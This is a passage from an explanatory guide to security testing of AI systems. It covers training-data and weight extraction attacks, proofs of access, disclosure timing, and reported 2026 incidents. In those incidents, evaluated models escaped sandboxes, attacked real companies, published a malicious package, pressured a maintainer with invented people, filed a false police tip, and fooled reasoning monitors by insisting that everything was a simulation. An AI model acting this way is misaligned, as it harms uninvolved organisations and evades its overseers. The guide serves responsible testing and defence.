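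Memorised text is more difficult because the tester has to look at the output to learn what the model is repeating. In the best-known example, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. After a few hundred repetitions, the model often began producing other text. Most of it was nonsense, but some was an exact copy of training data.

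OpenAI had not published its training data, so the team needed another way to tell which of ChatGPT's output was copied from it. They combined four public collections of web text into a nine-terabyte dataset and searched it for the output. They counted a match only if at least 50 tokens in a row were identical (a token is a word or part of one). They chose this minimum by comparing new news articles with an older dataset, where they found no accidental overlap longer than 25 tokens, and doubling that number.

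Researchers recovered more than 10,000 different passages of ChatGPT's training data with $200 of queries. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, their plain-language account, reports that over 5 per cent of ChatGPT's output was copied from its training data in the strongest configuration. With ordinary random prompts, the figure was 0.02 per cent.

They also searched 15,000 outputs for personal details and found memorised ones in 16.9 per cent. When an output seemed to contain personal details, they were real 85.8 per cent of the time. That figure applies to one model and one attack, but it is a good reason not to assume that a telephone number in an output is hallucinated.

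The method suits the principle of minimum proof, because the team confirmed each copy against text that was already public. However, it misses anything that is not in the public collections. When the researchers searched the web by hand for 494 outputs, they found 150 of them, compared with 70 in their own dataset. Both searches would miss the records that matter most, which are private ones that never appeared online. Only the owner can check for those, by searching its training data or by planting random codes there before training.

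Proving that a model leaks personal details takes far less data than measuring how often it does. If 16.9 per cent of outputs contain such details, a sample of 20 has about a 98 per cent chance of including at least one leak. A tester who only has to prove the leak can stop after a few dozen outputs. Software can mask anything that looks like an email address or telephone number before anyone reads the outputs. This software should run on the tester's own machine, since sending the outputs to an outside service creates another copy.

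Nasr and colleagues found the flaw on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August and then waited 90 days before publishing. The 90-day wait followed usual practice, but 50 days was a long time to wait before reporting an attack that anyone could type into a chatbot. In early August, several other people posted online about the same odd behaviour, without realising that the text the chatbot produced was training data.

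Developers have not prevented this kind of attack. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes two new attacks that recovered thousands of training examples from popular commercial models. *Retracing the Past* (2025) reports an attack that makes a model uncertain and needs no knowledge of the training data. Up to 22.2 per cent of attempts on Llama 2, a model anyone can download, produced verbatim text.

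The best example of careful publication comes from Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*. They gave four commercial models the opening words of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. Then they compared the output with the real book and calculated the share that the model had reproduced in long, nearly exact passages. For the first Harry Potter book, the best results were:

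| Model | Share of the book | Jailbreak needed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

Most of the team's experiments with other books still under copyright recovered 10 per cent or less. The team gave scores as evidence for those books and released full comparisons only for *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, which are out of copyright, so readers can judge the quality of the copying without receiving a pirated novel. A tester can do much the same with personal data by reporting the recovery rate for real records and printing only the planted ones.

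Ahmed and colleagues notified the four developers on 9 September 2025, within about a month of finding that the method worked, and three acknowledged the notice. When the 90 days ended, the method still worked on some of the systems. Memorisation is harder to repair than a missing check on a server because the memorised text is in the weights. The developer can block known attacks, retrain the model or withdraw it.

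### Proving access to weights

A tester who has broken into the server that holds a model's weights should prove it without transferring the weights, because the owner cannot take back a stolen copy.

The simplest proof is a listing of the files, their sizes and who may read them. It shows that the tester's account has permission to read the files, although encryption or another control might still protect their contents. For stronger proof, the tester can hash a file on the server. This requires reading the whole file, but only a short string leaves the server, and the owner can check it by hashing the same file.

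A hash alone may not prove that a tester could read a file, because many storage systems keep a ready-made hash beside each file, and a tester might see it without being able to open the file. The owner can rule this out by supplying a random word during the test. The tester then hashes the word and the file together, which requires reading the file. Developers usually split large models into many files, so hashing one is enough.

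Neither method shows whether someone could get the weights out of the building unnoticed. A model with a trillion parameters (the learned numbers) takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, at two bytes per parameter. Sending it over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 4.4 hours. Developers often store models in a compressed form, and at half a byte per parameter, the transfer takes about an hour.

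| Connection speed | Two bytes per number (2 TB) | Half a byte per number (0.5 TB) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 67 minutes |
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |

The tester can check whether anybody would notice exfiltration in time by sending a dummy file the same size as the weights to a machine that the owner controls. PTES lists the ability to detect and respond to exfiltration as something a test can measure, and the PCI Security Standards Council also allows testing of controls against data loss. The dummy should be full size because an alarm set to go off at 500 gigabytes won't respond to a 100-gigabyte sample. It should consist of random bytes because compression along the way could shrink a file of zeros to almost nothing. If the alarm recognises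 the real weights by their fingerprint, the owner should add the dummy's fingerprint to its list, or the test will make the defences look worse than they are.

Part of a model can also leak through its ordinary answers, without a break-in. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models this way.

Their attack relies on the shape of that layer. Inside the model, a list of h numbers represents the text so far. The final layer is a table of numbers, W, that turns this list into a score for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary:

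scores = W × (list of h numbers)

A vocabulary typically has tens of thousands of tokens, far more than h, which is 2,048 for one of the open models the team tested. Every list of scores is a mixture of the same h columns of W. Once an attacker has collected h lists, further lists add nothing new, so the attacker can find h by noting when this happens. A standard calculation on the collected lists then gives W scrambled by an unknown h-by-h table.

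OpenAI showed users figures for only the five most likely tokens, not the full list of scores. But users could raise the scores of tokens they chose. The team raised the scores of four tokens at a time, compared each with the fifth, and repeated this for the whole vocabulary.

The team first tried the attack on six open models whose dimensions are public, and got the hidden dimension right to within one for five of them. They then asked OpenAI for permission to test its models, and OpenAI approved tests on five. Most of the team worked at Google DeepMind, a competitor, so an attack without permission would have looked very much like industrial espionage. They recovered the full final layer only from ada and babbage, two small models, for under $20 in total. For two versions of GPT-3.5, they recovered only the hidden dimension and estimated that recovering the full layer would cost about $2,000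 for one and $8,000 for the other. They did not run that attack, in order to protect the weights.

OpenAI confirmed that the numbers were right. At its request, the team did not publish the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5, and they deleted all the data from the attack. They also notified every service they knew to be vulnerable, and several that were not vulnerable to this attack but might be to a variant. OpenAI and Google changed their products to make the attack harder before the paper came out.

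This is a very good example of minimum proof. The team demonstrated the whole method on open models, where it could do no harm, and took only a single number from the more valuable models, which the owner could check. But the procedure depends on the owner being willing to answer. If OpenAI had refused, the results on open models would still have shown that the method worked, but not that it worked on ChatGPT's models.

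In its older bounty rules, OpenAI asks researchers to submit work on the disclosure of weights or training data as papers, to a separate email address. That suits a study like this one, but anyone who finds a server from which strangers can download the weights should use the urgent route.

### When the owner doubts the finding

The main objection to minimum proof is that if the tester takes no copy of the data, the owner may not believe the report or may not know which customers to warn.

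Usually the owner already has everything it needs, provided the tester keeps a good record of what happened. For the stranger's conversation on day three, the record might read:

> On day 3 at 14:10:22 UTC, account heron-test-1 requested conversation 48213, and the server returned it (6,114 bytes). The contents were deleted on day 4 on the owner's instruction.

The owner can look up conversation 48213, see that it belongs to someone other than the tester, and find the request in its server logs. If the tester also hashed the response before deleting it, the owner can hash its own copy of what the server sent and check that the hashes match. Hashing is safe for a long conversation but not for a telephone number, because anyone with the hash could try every possible number until one matches. An internal record number is a better identifier than an email address, which is itself personal data.

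A bulk copy would not help much with notification either. It would show whose conversations were exposed, but the owner can find that in its own database. The owner has to search its logs to learn whose conversations an intruder took, because the tester's copy doesn't contain that information.

The objection is stronger when the owner keeps no logs or has a reason to deny the leak. Even then, the tester can offer to demonstrate the leak live using two of their own accounts, with a coordinator such as CERT/CC watching if the owner refuses to attend. The demonstration has to happen before the owner fixes the flaw, which is another reason to offer it in the first message. If a demonstration is impossible, one screenshot with personal details blacked out is a reasonable fallback, provided a contract permits it.

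A good record also helps when a dispute becomes public. In the McKinsey case, CodeWall could have answered most of Kiledjian's criticism with a list of the agent's queries, including row counts and times but no chat messages.

Chatbot output may have no record number to report. If a chatbot prints a stranger's medical history, the text is stored in the researcher's conversation on the company's server. The researcher should report the conversation's identifier, the prompt and the time, and delete any screenshots. They should not delete the conversation itself until the company confirms that it has saved what it needs, because the conversation may be the only evidence, and running the same prompt again may produce different output.

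The hardest case is when the exposed data has many owners. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) describes an attack on the hidden reasoning that commercial models produce before they answer. The researchers found 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials, such as passwords, in blocks of this reasoning scraped from public sources. No single company could have looked up all the people affected. The team therefore extracted and labelled the material in an isolated environment, and gave preliminary findings to the model providers and dataset platforms before publication so they could protect users.

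The researchers had to copy some data there, because they could warn a password's owner only if they knew the password was exposed. But they would not need to keep the passwords for long. The platform can find the original with only the dataset name, the row number and the type of credential.

Testers who use AI agents have to plan this more carefully, because an agent usually records everything it reads. If another company hosts the agent's model, that company also receives each response from the tested system. The tester should set the tools to save each request with the time, status and size of its response, and to discard the response's contents unless someone decides to keep them. The tester should also set a firm limit on how many rows the agent can fetch, because an agent told to "assess the impact" may fetch a thousand more strangers' conversations where a person could stop at the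 first.

The rules of engagement can set out the limits for each kind of data in a table like this one:

| Data | Sufficient proof | Forbidden | After accidental access |
|---|---|---|---|
| User data | A record from the tester's second account, a planted record or a row count | Downloading customers' records, or reading more of them to judge the damage | Stop, report at once with record numbers and times, and keep or delete the contents as the contract or policy requires |
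| Stored training data | A file listing with permissions, or a planted document | Copying the dataset or opening files at random | Stop, report the file's location, and make no further copies |
| Memorised training data | A planted code, a match with public text, or a small sample with personal details masked | Collecting or publishing real people's details | Report the prompt, model, time and conversation identifier, then delete other copies |
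| Weights in storage | A permission listing, a hash made on the owner's server, or the transfer of a dummy file | Moving any real weights off the server, or running the model from them | Stop any transfer, call the owner, and isolate the copy until the owner says how to destroy it |
| Weights inferred from answers | The full method on an open model, and one number that the owner can confirm | Extracting a layer without the owner's advance permission | Stop querying, report the method, and delete the results once the owner has checked them |

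## When a test affects people outside it

A contract can limit what a tester does to the owner's data, but it doesn't protect a stranger whose system the test reaches by mistake. In 2026, tests of AI models repeatedly reached strangers' systems by mistake, mostly in exercises meant to measure how well the models can hack.

In the usual exercise, called capture the flag, evaluators tell a model to break into an invented company's network and find a hidden piece of data. They often switch off the filters that block hacking in the public product, to see what the model can do without them. If the model can reach the internet during the exercise, it may attack a real company instead. That company hasn't signed anything, isn't on any contact list and doesn't know that a test is taking place.

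One telephone call is then no longer enough. The evaluator has to tell several parties, each of which can do something the others cannot:

- The affected organisation can close the hole and replace stolen passwords.
- The model's developer can check whether the same model is doing the same thing in other tests.
- The platforms the model used can remove its accounts and files.
- A national cyber agency can help find a victim who doesn't answer, and the police or a regulator may need to know about some kinds of harm.

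The affected organisation should be told first, because its passwords remain usable until it changes them. It may reasonably suspect fraud when a stranger writes that "our AI broke into your server", so the message should give the times of the access and the internet addresses the model used, which the recipient can check against its own logs. Because nobody authorised the access, the news may also start the recipient's legal deadlines for reporting a breach.

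### How the incidents came to light

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that somebody had broken into its systems. It had detected the intrusion with its own AI models, according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026). OpenAI's models had carried out the intrusion, but OpenAI didn't know this yet.

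OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a difficult hacking test in which models found ways out of their isolated environment, shared discoveries on an improvised message board and searched outside services for the answers. Some tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board were among these. An OpenAI security alert on 19 July led to an investigation, which linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI notified Hugging Face and publicly disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

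OpenAI had an earlier chance to stop this. In late May, an internal team saw models using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July, after the models had crashed a shared service, the security team opened an incident, but the leaders of that response did not know that the board existed. They repaired the service and the tests resumed. By 8 July, the models had found another way out. The urgent finding had not passed from one team to another within the same company, and a contact list for outside parties would not have fixed that.

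OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents, all involving test environments from Irregular, an outside testing firm. Anthropic had told its Claude models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

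In one incident, a model attacked a real company that shared a name with the test's fictional target. In a second, a model published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. In a third, a model that could not reach its intended target broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. It reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

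OpenAI's models had also reached the internet in Irregular's tests. OpenAI (2026) says Irregular reported this on 29 July. In one run, a model exploited a real website whose address matched the name of a fictional target. OpenAI does not say whether this was the site that Claude had attacked.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a separate incident in its *Incident Report*. It had run one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models and had deliberately given them internet access. On 28 July, AISI's own security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers, and AISI stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour.

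AISI's investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, the first on 25 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, a model offered malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August and published its report the next day.

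### Incidents outside hacking exercises

A model can also affect people outside a test when nobody has asked it to hack anything. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) reports that on 18 June, an agent in an internal OpenAI test was researching public spending on medicines when it broke into a portal run by Services Australia, a government agency. The government learned of the breach almost three months later, according to Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026). ABC News' *'Extreme concern'* (2026) reported that the prime minister made it public in late September. OpenAI apologised on 29 September and acknowledged that it should have notified the government promptly. ABC News published *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) three days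 later.

On 18 July, an Anthropic model submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police without breaking into any system. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the form, indicating that it might have information about a case. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), and published a report on 9 October. Anthropic's report also disclosed that a model had submitted forms to an unnamed government website when it should have stopped before submission.

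The police called the delay unacceptable. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes them saying the cases "involve real victims, grieving families". A false tip can waste a detective's time even if the form works as designed, and a security team looking for intrusions would probably miss it.

### How long each notice took

| Incident | Detected | Developer told | Affected party told | Public told |
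|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face, July | By Hugging Face, no later than 16 July; by OpenAI on 19 July | OpenAI's own test | Hugging Face already knew of the intrusion; OpenAI confirmed its role by 21 July | Intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Three Claude incidents in Irregular's environments, from April | 24 July | Anthropic found them itself | Notices sent 27 July; one organisation not reached by 30 July | 30 July |
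| A fourth Claude incident, January | August or later | Anthropic found it itself | By September, exact date not given | September |
| OpenAI models in Irregular's environment | Date not given | 29 July | By 4 August, exact date not given | 4 August |
| AISI's tests, 25 to 28 July | 28 July | OpenAI on 3 August; date for Anthropic not given | GitHub before publication; exact dates for others not given | 4 August |
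| Services Australia, 18 June | Date not given | OpenAI's own test | Almost three months later | Late September |
| Philadelphia police, 18 July | Date not given | Anthropic's own test | 7 October | 9 October |

In the Irregular cases, most of the delay came before anybody noticed. The earliest of Anthropic's three incidents dates to April, so at least 88 days passed before the notices of 27 July. At the illustrative rate of 0.01 per day used earlier, outsiders would have about a 59 per cent chance of exploiting the same hole in that time.

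Anthropic could still have notified the victims sooner. It identified the incidents on a Friday and sent the notices on Monday. Three days is quick compared with the other cases, but a company whose passwords have been stolen would surely prefer to hear the next day.

AISI took six days to tell OpenAI. It had already stopped its own tests, so the delay did not prolong the incident at AISI. But OpenAI's models were also being tested elsewhere, and a short warning on 28 July would have let the company look for similar behaviour before AISI had finished counting the actions.

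### What became of the data and credentials

At Hugging Face, the models obtained limited private data and credentials for production systems and the company's messaging platform. They also copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. OpenAI's narrative of the incident omits how long that copy stayed public and what happened to the other data. Anyone could have downloaded the public copy, so deleting OpenAI's own copies would not have been enough.

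In the Anthropic case that affected user data most seriously, the model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic's September assessment adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, neither of which the July report mentioned. The victim needs to hear about deletions immediately because it may have to restore the records from a backup before the backup expires.

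The malicious package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 systems, one of which belonged to a security company. It sent that company's credentials to a collection point the model had set up, and the model used them to enter the company's database. The registry's security systems removed the package, but it had already sent the credentials. Anthropic said in July that it was working with the two organisations it had reached to repair the damage. Neither that report nor the summary of the September assessment says whether the victims replaced their credentials or whether Anthropic deleted the copied data.

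In the third incident, the model had also read an exposed credential before it stopped, and again the report does not say what happened to the credential. For the fourth incident, the September summary says only that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic says it has notified everyone affected.

According to Irregular's investigation, OpenAI's model found credentials for the website it attacked and used them to operate the site. As of 4 August, Irregular had identified no effect beyond the site's own data, but OpenAI does not say what that data was or whether anybody kept a copy.

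The main problem AISI describes is that agents left accounts, files and messages on GitHub, a platform for sharing code, and other agents in the same tests found and reused them. GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's model had left in public. AISI and GitHub removed the leftover material, which would otherwise have helped later agents or criminals, and notified the GitHub users whom the agents had contacted. AISI describes no theft of third-party data.

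The Australian breach did not expose individuals' medical records, according to Smalley and Greig. It is unclear what else the agent retrieved or whether OpenAI kept any of it. In Philadelphia, the model took nothing, and the police marked its tip as spam.

If a test affects someone outside it, the evaluator should tell them, without waiting to be asked, which records and credentials the model reached, where every copy is and what the model changed. As with a client, the evaluator should leave passwords out of the message and ask before destroying its copies.

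### What the evaluators changed

AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests and promised three changes before resuming them. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, AISI says it has made those changes with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It has tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run and reassessed how it designs them. Most testing could then resume. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests.

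Anthropic set rules for every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists them:

1. The test runs without internet access by default, and the evaluator verifies this before every evaluation.
2. The model first tries to escape from the environment, under close human supervision, so that the evaluator can repair any weaknesses.
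3. The evaluator confirms that the task has a solution.
4. The prompt states which targets and actions are allowed.
5. A monitor watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model leaves the agreed scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise.

The wording of the prompt also changed. Evaluators should write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The first is a clear instruction whether or not the connection is open, but the second is false if the connection is open by mistake, which gives the model a reason to treat real companies as part of the simulation.

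Better instructions will not be enough on their own. Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 per cent. At 30 per cent per run, the chance of at least one such action in ten independent runs is 97 per cent. Anthropic is unsure how well these results apply to real systems, but an evaluator may run the same exercise hundreds of times.

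The monitor also needs evidence the model cannot influence. Anthropic found that monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run would have missed the malicious package, because Mythos 5 had argued so persuasively in its reasoning that everything was a simulation. Anthropic's new live monitors caught this behaviour reliably. AISI's alert came from network traffic, which showed data being sent outside regardless of the model's assumptions about its destination.

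OpenAI promised on 4 August to review its stop conditions, its handling of credentials, and its notification and escalation procedures. By 23 October, it had isolated its training and testing environments more strongly, as its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes. After the false police tip, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Outside reviews are at different stages. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published an independent report on the Hugging Face incident on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own. METR has also signed an agreement, initially for eight weeks, to investigate Anthropic's four incidents. The agreement allows Anthropic's staff to share confidential information. AISI said in August that it and METR were still settling the scope of METR's review. Irregular was preparing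 a white paper on containing such tests safely.

In November, Australia's government published *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), which advises organisations to rehearse emergency shutdowns and give agents short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly. It warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Short-lived credentials would limit what a stranger could do with a token that an agent leaves in public.

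Most of these measures are meant to prevent an incident or stop one. Anthropic's rules for outside evaluators require an alert to a person but set no deadline for telling the developer or an affected stranger. A contract could fill the gap with a term such as:

If a model reaches a system outside the agreed scope, the evaluator stops every run of that exercise and tells the developer within four hours. As soon as the evaluator can identify the affected organisation, it tells them too. If nobody there replies within 24 hours, the evaluator asks the national cyber agency for help. The evaluator and the developer can each warn an affected organisation without the other's approval.

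An evaluator and a developer may each have commercial reasons to finish an investigation before telling anyone else, and either could use a nondisclosure agreement to delay warning the people affected.

### Whether to publish before the repairs are finished

The discoveries of July 2026 are good evidence for early publication. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's announcement and found victims who had not noticed anything for months. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and two days later Irregular told OpenAI about incidents in the same environment. If OpenAI had waited for its full report of 26 August, those victims' stolen passwords might have stayed in use for another month.

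Early publication can also put the victims at risk. When Anthropic published on 30 July, it had not yet reached the third organisation, so readers learned that a company had been vulnerable to well-known attack methods before the company itself did. Anthropic reduced the risk by naming none of the victims and withholding most of the transcripts. But details such as a shared name can still help somebody identify a victim, and the vulnerability may still be unfixed.

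Anthropic attributed two mistakes partly to its wish to disclose quickly. Its first search missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident, and it made claims about what the models believed that it later considered too strong. In July, the company wrote that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment. By September, after closer study, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the real internet as simulated. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found no further cases of similar or worse severity.

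These mistakes are a reason to publish less at first, but not to delay publication. To start checking their own environments, other evaluators needed to know only that models had reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed and had attacked real systems. They did not need the victims' circumstances or a theory of why the models acted this way. Evaluators can share a warning like this privately on the first day, and publicly once the victims have had a few days to change their passwords.

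AISI came fairly close to following this order. It contained the incident on the day it found it, notified GitHub before publishing, and told the public after a week. A few days' silence can protect a victim while it makes repairs. But Services Australia did not hear of its breach for three months, and that delay did not protect it because the agency could not fix the weakness until it knew about it.

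## Storing, returning and destroying test data

In the chatbot test, the tester deleted the stranger's conversation on day four, but the laptop's usual overnight backup still contained it. If the tester had also asked an AI tool to summarise the server's response, the company hosting the tool's model would have had a copy too.

To delete test data, the tester has to know where it went. The PCI Security Standards Council recommends that before the test, the parties write down how long they will keep evidence and how they will destroy it. It defines evidence broadly, to include screenshots, raw tool output, database files, logs, photographs and recordings.

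### The inventory

The tester should keep a list of test data and add a line whenever a new copy appears, because a list written from memory on the last day will miss some. The usual places are:

- the tester's laptop, including notes, temporary files and the testing tool's own recordings
- shared drives where colleagues check the report
- chat and ticket systems, which may also email a pasted screenshot to everyone following the discussion
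- backups of all of these
- the report and its drafts
- the owner's email and bug tickets, where a developer may have pasted a customer's conversation while repairing the flaw

Each line needs a deletion date and a named keeper. Without a name, two colleagues can each assume the other has deleted the file.

*How is my data protected during and after penetration testing?* (Whitehorn, 2021) describes how the testing firm Secure Ideas stores and destroys client data. Its testers encrypt the data as soon as they save it, then move it from their own machines to an encrypted archive that automatically deletes old material. The firm keeps the final report long-term but destroys scan results and other client data shortly after the report is final, or sooner if the client asks. Whitehorn doesn't say how many days this takes, so a client who wants a deadline has to put one in the contract.

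Deleting test data early reduces the risk of a leak. The four copies in the earlier example had about a 4 per cent chance of at least one leak in a year. If all four were deleted after 30 days, the chance would be about 0.3 per cent.

### Logs at the model provider

Testers can use language models to write attacks, run tests and grade answers. Unless the model runs on the tester's own machine, the provider keeps the data it receives for as long as its terms allow. The table compares the standard terms that OpenAI and Anthropic offered developers in late 2026.

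| Data | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts and answers | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days |
| Uploaded files | Until the customer deletes them or they expire | Until the customer deletes them or they expire |
| Batches of requests | Until the customer deletes them | 29 days |
| Records of hosted agents | Until the customer deletes them | Until the customer deletes them |
| Content that suggests misuse | Longer than 30 days if reasonably necessary to prevent harm | Up to 2 years, and the classifiers' scores up to 7 years |

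Anthropic's pages differ on the first row. *API and data retention* says the company does not keep prompts and answers by default, except for its most capable models. *How long do you store my organization's data?* says the company deletes them within 30 days. A tester should plan for the longer period.

The last row matters most to testers, because attack prompts look like misuse. If a tester pastes a customer's record into a prompt and Anthropic's classifiers flag it, the company may keep the exchange for two years. A tester who promised the client deletion within 30 days would then have unknowingly broken that promise.

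OpenAI and Anthropic both offer some customers zero data retention, under which the provider does not store prompts and answers after it has replied. OpenAI has to approve each customer, and Anthropic's sales team has to enable the arrangement. Anthropic does not block features that the arrangement excludes, so a tester who uploads a file gets no warning that file uploads are not covered. The playground on Anthropic's developer site is also excluded. Even under zero data retention, OpenAI keeps images for manual review if they may show child sexual abuse.

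The most capable models have stricter terms. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six, including Claude Fable 5.2, for which the company keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days by default. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reason, that some attacks are spread over many requests and can't be detected by checking one request at a time. Anthropic is giving eligible customers a temporary zero-retention option for their own internal business applications, but a testing firm would have to ask whether attacking a client's system counts as such an application.

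OpenAI chose another solution to the same problem, described in its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The content stays on the customer's own servers, or on OpenAI's under a key that only the customer holds. Automated checks look for patterns across requests and send OpenAI only the type of risk they found. This suits security testing well because the testing firm can control when the content is deleted, though the firm is also responsible for deleting it.

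An agent that writes and runs code on the tester's laptop may leave a record that is kept longer than that of an ordinary prompt. If a company uses Anthropic's Compliance API, an interface for auditing its staff's use of Claude, Anthropic stores transcripts of Claude Code sessions for six years by default. The company can set a shorter period and should do so before the first test.

The tester's attacks pass through the chatbot to the model its owner rents, so the model's developer may log them under the owner's account. Only the owner can look up the terms of that account and delete anything stored there, so the inventory should list this copy with the owner as its keeper.

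### Residue in the tested system

A test also leaves things behind in the system it attacked, such as accounts, planted documents and stored memories. In the AISI incident of July 2026, agents reused material that other agents had left on GitHub, which shows why somebody has to remove it. The PCI Security Standards Council wants testers to document every change they made, so that the owner can remove the accounts and the testers' tools. The final report should explain how to clean up and how to check that the defences are back on. In one of the council's example cases, the tester also has to identify new accounts and orders at the end of each day, which is safer than reconstructing the list later.

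Planted documents are harder to remove from a chatbot than from an ordinary website. A chatbot that searches documents usually splits each one into passages and stores a numerical version of every passage in an index. Deleting the file may leave the index entries in place, and the chatbot can still quote them. The tester should put a random code in every planted document so that the owner can search the files and the index for it after the clean-up. Asking the chatbot about the document is a weaker check, because it may fail to find a passage that is still there.

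Deletion can also be slow. OpenAI removes an index from its servers 30 days after a customer deletes it.

Real customers may have received answers based on a planted document while it was in the system. The owner can find those conversations in the search logs. If the document contained a prompt injection, the owner should also check whether the chatbot saved a note from it in the memory it keeps for those customers. Searching for the document's identifying code may miss such a note, because the chatbot may have written "prefers links to example.com" without the code. It is safest to plant documents where only test accounts can reach them, then delete everything stored for those accounts. If all users share one memory, the owner can save a copy of it before the test and compare that copy with the memory afterwards.

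A tester may also fine-tune a model, meaning train it further on a small set of examples, to see whether this removes its safeguards. If it does, the resulting model will help with almost anything. The tester has to delete that model, the uploaded examples and the record of the training job. OpenAI keeps the uploaded files and the job records until the customer deletes them, unless the files have an expiry date.

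Some residue should stay until the retest. The tester needs the two accounts from day three to check the repair on day eight and may need them again for other findings.

### Data that has already trained a model

Attack prompts can end up in a model's training data. OpenAI does not train on data sent through its developer interface unless the customer opts in, and Anthropic requires express permission to train on what it retains. Consumer accounts are riskier. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* explains that users can allow the company to use their chats to improve Claude. A tester who tries a prompt in a personal account with that setting on may be giving Anthropic the client's secrets to train on. The chatbot's owner may also train its own model on customer conversations, so it needs a list of test accounts to exclude.

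Deleting a file after a model has been trained on it does not remove its effect on the model. The model stores no separate record of each example. Each example changes the weights slightly, and training on later examples starts from the changed weights.

Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0, and each training example moves it halfway towards a target. Example A has the target 10, so the weight moves to 5. Example B has the target 2, so the weight then moves to 3.5. If the owner tries to remove A's effect by subtracting its original change of 5, the weight becomes −1.5, but a model trained only on B would have the weight 1. The results differ because B's change depended on where A had left the weight. A real model has billions of weights and far more examples.

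The reliable way to remove test data from a model is to return to a copy of the weights saved before the data entered training, and train again without it. This may take an afternoon for a small fine-tuned model but can cost millions of dollars for a large commercial one, so the developer of a large model is more likely to filter its answers, which hides the data without removing it. Developers can also adjust the weights so that the model stops producing a particular text, a technique called unlearning, but it is hard to show that no other prompt would bring the text back.

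A few attack prompts among billions of training examples will probably do little harm to the model, but they can make the retest unreliable, because a model that has learned to refuse those exact prompts may pass without being any safer. The tester should therefore keep some variants of the prompts out of the system until the retest.

### Dangerous answers

Suppose a tester gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen more contagious. The answer contains no personal data, so privacy law doesn't protect it, but a leak could help somebody cause great harm. The leaked instructions would also remain usable, unlike a password, which its owner can change.

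Such answers need tighter storage than the rest of the evidence, such as an encrypted offline drive that only a short list of people may open. The prompt should be kept on a separate drive, because anyone who has it can obtain the answer again until the developer fixes the flaw. The final report should describe the subject and give an expert's rating of the answer's accuracy and usefulness, without quoting the answer.

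Copies of test data tend to multiply during grading. If a tester used another company's model to score 500 answers, that company would receive all 500, and its classifiers would probably flag many of them. Running the grading model on the tester's own machine avoids this. A human specialist can read the few answers that need expert review on the same machine instead of receiving a file.

The developer may need one complete answer from the model to understand the failure, since the same prompt may give a different answer next time. After the developer confirms that it can open its copy, the tester should destroy all other copies. The scores and the specialist's reasons are enough for most comparisons with future models, although researchers sometimes want to keep everything for this purpose.

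### Clearing, purging and destroying

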